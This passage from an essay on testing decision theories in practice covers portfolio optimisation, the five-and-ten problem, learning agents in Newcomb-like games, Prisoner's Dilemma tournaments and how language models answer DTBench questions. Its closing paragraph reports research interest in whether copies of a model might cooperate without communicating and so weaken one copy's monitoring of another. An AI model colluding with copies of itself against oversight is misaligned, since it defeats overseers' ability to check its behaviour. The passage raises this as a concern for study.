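These add up to 0.17, so the investor should put 635% of her money in the first and −535% in the second, selling borrowed shares of the second to buy more of the first. Her average return is still 8%, but its standard deviation rises from about 20% to 26%.

More data would reduce such errors, but slowly. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal division with 25 investments, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the 500-year figure as an argument for simple rules. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins calls this a great story but warns that the research behind it is messier.

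Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, blame the result largely on the design of the tests, which focused on portfolios with large estimation errors and extreme trading. They found that Markowitz's approach often beat equal division, although trading costs could use up the gain. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) reports that four strategies beat equal division by ignoring average returns and using better estimates of how returns vary. This fits DeMiguel and colleagues' conclusion that errors about average returns caused most of the harm.

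Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal division than before, but none did so on every dataset and measure. On the 24 US portfolios, Markowitz's basic method now had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal division. But equal division won on the same data when measured by the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, so the winner can depend on the measure even when no predictor is involved.

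Theorists have since explained why equal division does so well. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that it approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of investments grows, if a single common factor drives all returns and the other risks cancel out. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal division has the lowest risk exactly when the sum of an investment's covariances with all the investments, including itself, is the same for every investment. Investors can also combine equal division with holding the overall market. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, tested a strategy that shifts money between the two and found that it would have earned more than either from 1995 to 2024, after trading costs.

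The poor results came mainly from the inputs, since the same method did very well with hindsight. But treating a ten-year average as the true average is also a mistake in applying expected utility, because the calculation should include the investor's uncertainty about the true average. Some of the 14 models allowed for this uncertainty with methods like Smith and Winkler's, but still did poorly. One of them moved the estimates in the right direction but not far enough, and it had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division on every dataset reported except the one with only three investments.

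### How long to think about lunch

Even choosing a meal, the LessWrong sceptic's example, raises the problem of how long to spend deciding. Suppose a woman at lunch can order soup, which is worth 10 to her, or curry, which is equally likely to be worth 6 or 16. Curry has an expected value of 11, so without further thought she should order it. If she spends five minutes recalling her last visit, she will remember whether the curry was good, and can order it if it was and soup if it wasn't. Her expected value would then be 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13. If she values the five minutes at 1, she should spend them thinking, because that leaves her with 12 instead of 11.

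But that calculation also took time. To know whether it was worth doing, she would have to weigh its likely benefit against the time it would take, which is another calculation. She could ask the same question about that one, and so on without end, so she would never order if she had to justify each step before taking it.

At lunch, the stakes limit how much any of this matters. If she would otherwise order curry immediately, working out that she should think first gains her at most 1, because she gains 2 from thinking but loses 1 by doing it. If working that out uses up more than 1, she would do better to skip it. But she would need to know these numbers to be sure, and finding them out takes time too.

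In his 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, the economist Barton Lipman modeled the whole sequence, including the choice of what to calculate, the choice of how to make that choice, and every further level. He gave conditions under which the sequence converges, so that it makes sense to speak of a best choice that takes all the levels into account. This helps an economist who wants to describe people with limited time as choosing well, but it helps the woman at lunch less because she would have to find that choice.

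Later researchers had a designer or psychologist do the optimising instead of the agent. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging a whole program by how well it does on a given machine in a given environment, without requiring a justification for each step. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths similarly study which mental shortcuts make the best use of limited time and effort. On this view, "spend five minutes on lunch" can be a good habit even if the woman never calculates why. But the designer or psychologist still has to decide how long to search for a good habit and know which problems the agent will face.

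The regress is no problem for an idealised theory, whose agents think instantly and without effort. But a realistic theory could tell the woman to show that deliberating is worthwhile before she does it. That rule would be at fault, because she would be unable to follow it even if her inputs were perfect and she made no mistakes.

### Does practice find faults in the rule?

Better inputs or a better calculation would have solved the problems with the oil leases, the manager's projects and the portfolios without replacing expected utility. Only the regress involves a fault in a rule, and a little reasoning is enough to discover it without anyone suffering from it in practice. This fits the generalisation that practice mostly exposes faults of input and application, while thinking through invented cases exposes faults in rules.

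A few examples are weak support for the generalisation, though, and the way people interpret results also favours it. Anyone who blames every bad result on a false belief or a badly framed problem, as the shop owner's defender could, will conclude that practice never finds a fault in the rule.

A more informative test is whether a method does better once people fix its inputs or the way they apply it. Atlantic Richfield used its bidding method for more than 30 years, and Capen says it gave reasonable forecasts of how many leases the company would win and how much it would spend. Attempts to repair Markowitz's method have had mixed results. If people keep improving their inputs and still do worse than someone using a cruder rule, they have some reason to doubt their own rule.

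Invented cases also helped to explain the practical failures. Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options is as artificial as Newcomb's boxes, and they stipulate the true values. But unlike the agent in most philosophers' puzzles, the manager doesn't know those values. A theorist could have written such a case before any oil company lost money, and perhaps someone did. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* remembers a 1956 collection on mathematics describing how the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost. At Atlantic, practice gave people a reason to look for the mistake and showed that people keep making it after repeated losses.

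A critic could reply that a theory nobody can apply well is defective, wherever we locate the fault. This is a strong objection to a theory offered as advice, because an investor with ten years of data gains nothing from hearing that her method would work with 250 years of it.

If the theory is only a standard for judging decisions, its defenders can say that it explains why an investor should divide her money equally among assets. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that as uncertainty about returns grows without limit, the best portfolio for an investor who guards against the worst case approaches equal division. But people divided their money equally long before anyone proved this, so the theory didn't suggest the practice but justified it later.

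The critic's reply favours neither EDT nor CDT over the other. Bidders, managers and small investors can treat their options as evidence only of what those options cause, so both theories give them the same advice and require the same estimates. The reply counts more heavily against FDT in problems with predictors, because an agent needs a diagram to begin the calculation, and nobody has a general method for drawing one.

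## What do programs that follow a decision theory reveal?

The LessWrong sceptic wanted researchers to write decision theories as programs and run them. A programmer has to spell out steps that a philosopher can leave vague, including how an agent works out what would happen if it took an action it won't take. That step can go wrong even in a choice much simpler than deciding what to eat for dinner.

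### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a sensible-looking program for this agent that takes the $5.

The agent and its surroundings are two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The agent can take $5 or $10, and the surroundings pay it whatever it takes. The agent spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it proves one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

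If the program searches for long enough, it will find an unexpected proof of this statement, which we can call P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

The proof relies on two facts about logic. One is that a formal system counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. The other is Löb's theorem, from 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, and it holds that if such a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P itself. The argument then goes as follows:

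1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds it. According to P, the $5 bill pays more, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The surroundings pay it $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is also true.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent can prove this much by examining the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P. It does so, and takes the $5.

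The agent can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. This doesn't contradict P, because any statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true of an agent that takes the $5. But the agent's code responds only to proofs in which taking the $5 yields more money. More thinking won't correct the mistake, since P is true.

A LessWrong post, *Question: Issue with the 5-10 Problem*, objects to the second step because a proof may exist that the agent doesn't have time to find. The search therefore has to be long enough to find the proof, but it doesn't need unlimited time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited memory and speed.

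The same circular reasoning can be useful. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so its conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Critch shows that programs with limited resources can also cooperate in this way, which makes the forum's example of negotiating with someone who can read an AI's source code somewhat more realistic.

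### Attempts at a repair

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds. It takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But someone could rewrite the environment so that it calculates the same payoffs in a more complicated way. This would lengthen the straightforward proof but hardly change the circular one, so the agent could find the circular one first.

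An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so it can't calculate what it would get given that it took the $10 without dividing zero by zero. If it is slightly uncertain about its own choice, the calculation has an answer, but that answer may not be sensible. For example, an agent may be sure that it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly, so it always goes left, even if the right-hand path is better.

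A programmer could make the agent occasionally choose at random, so that it learns the result of taking the $10. This often works, but an act done rarely and at random can have different results from the same act done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a small random chance of theft but would turn away a habitual thief. The agent could therefore learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable.

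A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses two other repairs. One hides the agent's code from the part of the program that looks for proofs. This blocks the second step above, but only by separating the agent from its surroundings again. In the other, which the commenter prefers, the agent works out the highest payoff it can prove each option guarantees, then takes the option with the highest guarantee. It can easily prove that taking the $10 bill guarantees at least $10, so whatever it takes must have a guarantee at least that high. If its proofs are reliable, it will get at least that much, which is possible only if it takes the $10. However, in more complicated surroundings it may be unable to prove a good guarantee for the better option.

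The sceptic doubted that the new theories could handle easy problems, and the five-and-ten problem supports that doubt. It is especially awkward for FDT, which already requires agents to suppose something impossible. But the older theories have trouble with it too. An agent that follows EDT can divide zero by zero. CDT recommends the $10 once someone has drawn a diagram that separates the agent's act from everything else, but Demski and Garrabrant think making this separation is most of the work. People take the $10 easily, and the two researchers admit they don't yet understand how.

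Researchers found this fault by analysing the program. Running it might not have revealed the fault, because if the search stops before finding the circular proof, the agent takes the $10 by default and appears to work. The sceptic was right to want theories stated precisely, but in this case the precise statement was more useful than running the program.

### What trial and error teaches

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that start without a decision theory and learn from rewards. Each agent estimates how much reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and tries the others less and less often.

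In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to choose each option, but cannot foresee how a random choice will turn out. Let *q* be the agent's probability of one-boxing. The opaque box holds 10 with probability *q* and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box holds 5. The average rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10*q*
- Two-boxing: 10*q* + 5
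- The policy as a whole: *q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*) × (10*q* + 5) = 5 + 5*q*

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10 per round. But whatever *q* is, the agent finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, so it two-boxes more often. This lowers *q*, and if the agent settles on a policy, it will two-box every time and earn 5 per round.

Bell and colleagues proved that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, under which no other action would do better than the ones it takes. This condition is close to Jeffrey's test for decisions. If the agent settled on any other policy, it would eventually learn that a different action was better and change its policy. The proof assumes that the agent never entirely stops experimenting. An agent that stopped early could keep one-boxing because it had never learned what two-boxing pays.

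A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change smoothly with the agent's policy, but the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death knows the man's policy but cannot foresee a coin toss. The only ratifiable policy, and also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always chooses the city it currently rates higher never mixes the two evenly, so its policy never settles.

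Agents whose choices vary more gradually with their estimates can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and surviving is worth 10, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, these agents reliably learned this policy, as long as the randomness in their choices decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where even these agents almost certainly never settle on a policy, because they move away from the only ratifiable one whenever they get near it.

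Simulations suggested a simpler case of the same kind. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies its probabilities, and it loses ten times as much from a defeat as it gains from a win. After it has mostly played rock, paper looks best, and after it has mostly played paper, scissors does. In one set of runs, the agents kept switching, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues believe that the switching never ends but have not proved it, so the evidence for this comes from running the programs.

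The agents that learned to two-box earned half of what they could have, so these results don't show that two-boxing is rational. The agents compared actions while the prediction stayed almost the same, much as a causal decision theorist would. Other researchers have built agents that estimate the value of whole policies, and Bell and colleagues report that these usually learn the policy to which EDT assigns the highest expected utility.

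The same agent learns to one-box instead if the predictor foresees each actual choice, even a random one, with 90% accuracy, because one-boxing then earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learning agents maximised expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suggests borrowing from causal decision theory where that behaviour is undesirable.

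Bell and colleagues give an example of how a careful trial of self-driving cars could mislead. Suppose a car drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks better. But if a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys will take longer, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. This effect doesn't show up in the trial because randomizing the car's behavior prevents other drivers from learning what to expect.

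### Tournaments and algebra

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against each other. Each program followed a strategy for this one game, not a decision theory. The tournaments could not distinguish EDT from CDT, because cooperating now can cause the other player to cooperate later. But they are a famous attempt to learn about good choices by running programs, and later mathematical work showed something the tournaments had not.

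In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The winner of the first tournament, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Entrants to the second tournament knew about the 14 earlier programs. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of their new programs would have done much better than Tit for Tat in the first tournament, but Tit for Tat won again. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the qualities Axelrod saw in successful programs: they never defect first, they retaliate, they forgive, and they are easy for other players to understand.

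Later tournaments gave Tit for Tat less of an advantage. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the surviving programs and got the same winner, but found that the original field particularly favoured it. Tit for Tat also does badly if players sometimes defect by mistake, because two copies can then keep punishing each other. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across varied conditions. But computers can find strong new strategies by trial and error. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained programs against more than 170 opponents, and the trained programs all won standard tournaments against the whole collection.

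In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson published a result that three decades of tournaments had not revealed. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relationship between her own average payoff and her opponent's, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant" because the derivation sets a matrix's determinant to zero. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes their tools as fairly straightforward probability theory and linear algebra, but we can check an example without matrices.

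Suppose a woman chooses her moves according to this table:

| Last round | Her chance of cooperating next | Change | Her last payoff | Opponent's last payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 3 | 3 |
| Only she cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The "change" is her chance of cooperating next minus what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, it equals

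[(her payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1)] / 26

Her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so its changes average zero over a long game, and so must the part in square brackets. Her average payoff therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as her opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives the opponent 1.91 per round and her 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both get only 1. Tit for Tat, by contrast, can never outscore its opponent in a match.

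Extortion works less well when it becomes common. If two players both use the woman's strategy, each one's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's. That is possible only if both average 1, while two players using Tit for Tat average 3. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, showed that zero-determinant strategies are not stable in a population where successful strategies spread, and that they evolve into less coercive ones.

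In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated evolving populations using every pair from 164 strategies, including zero-determinant ones. Programs with long memories and complicated behavior outperformed many that do well in two-player matches. Some of the programs they trained evolved a "handshake", a series of moves that let them recognize copies of themselves and resist invaders.

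A tournament can rank only the strategies entered in it, while algebra can cover a whole class of strategies at once. This supports the forum user's claim that thinking can find what repeated trials miss, although Press and Dyson found a kind of strategy for a game, not a flaw in a theory of rational choice. Simulations then helped show how such strategies fare among many others, which can't be judged from their success in single matches.

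### Asking language models

Researchers can also ask a language model what it would do. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 407 questions about capability and 130 about attitude, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have correct answers whichever theory one prefers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a capability question about whether a woman who will face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem should buy a sleep mask. Attitude questions have no agreed answer and require the model to take a side, for example on whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Scoring the two separately helps distinguish a model that prefers one-boxing from one that has misunderstood the problem.

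The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to choose EDT's answers to the attitude questions. Those models are now out of date. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, got 98% of the capability questions right. Guessing gets 40% right.

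The correlation has held up longer than the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model found it again among recent Claude models, and found that agreement with EDT rose when models used more computation to answer. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 and, according to its title, they take one box but also smoke in Smoking Lesion. FDT recommends both choices, and so does EDT if the tickle defence works.

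DTBench can't easily distinguish EDT from FDT because the two theories nearly always agree on its questions, as members of its team explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*. Some attitude questions also measure something other than attitudes toward decision theories. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. A model that answers "no" counts as siding with CDT, but its answer may only mean that it thinks the assistant has no such duty.

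Anthropic therefore looked at 102 answers in which Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer in 10. This suggests that the model tends to favour FDT, though nobody had checked whether it was right about what FDT recommends.

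One of these answers concerned a demand for money with the same structure as the termite letter. The model identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue against paying, and inferred that "no" was the expected answer. It had learned their argument accurately, but its agreement is no new reason to think they are right.

Training can also change a model's opinion without giving it a better argument. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. Each player could in effect give up 1 point to give the other 2. The researchers scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15 in its group, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

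If half of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though each would earn 1 if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected. As with the agents that learned to two-box, the scoring compares actions without counting how a change of policy would affect everyone.

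After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Kimi called it irrational to cooperate with a copy in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The training did not change how strong the case for CDT is. The researchers chose a simple setting where the effect would be easy to produce, so it may be much weaker in commercial training.

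The correlation between capability and agreement with EDT is also poor evidence for EDT. More capable models may respond to the strength of the arguments for one-boxing, or developers may have trained them on more text by people who favour it. Among philosophers, expertise is correlated with the opposite answer, since most specialists in decision theory take both boxes. Anyone who counts the models' answers as evidence for EDT has to explain why the specialists' answers aren't at least as strong evidence against it.

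Models' answers are better evidence about the models than about which decision theory is right. Anthropic wants to know whether copies of a model might cooperate without communicating, because such cooperation could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses the share of matching answers to measure how similar two models are. A model could still contribute to the dispute between theories by inventing a puzzle or finding a mistake in a proof, and people could then check the result.
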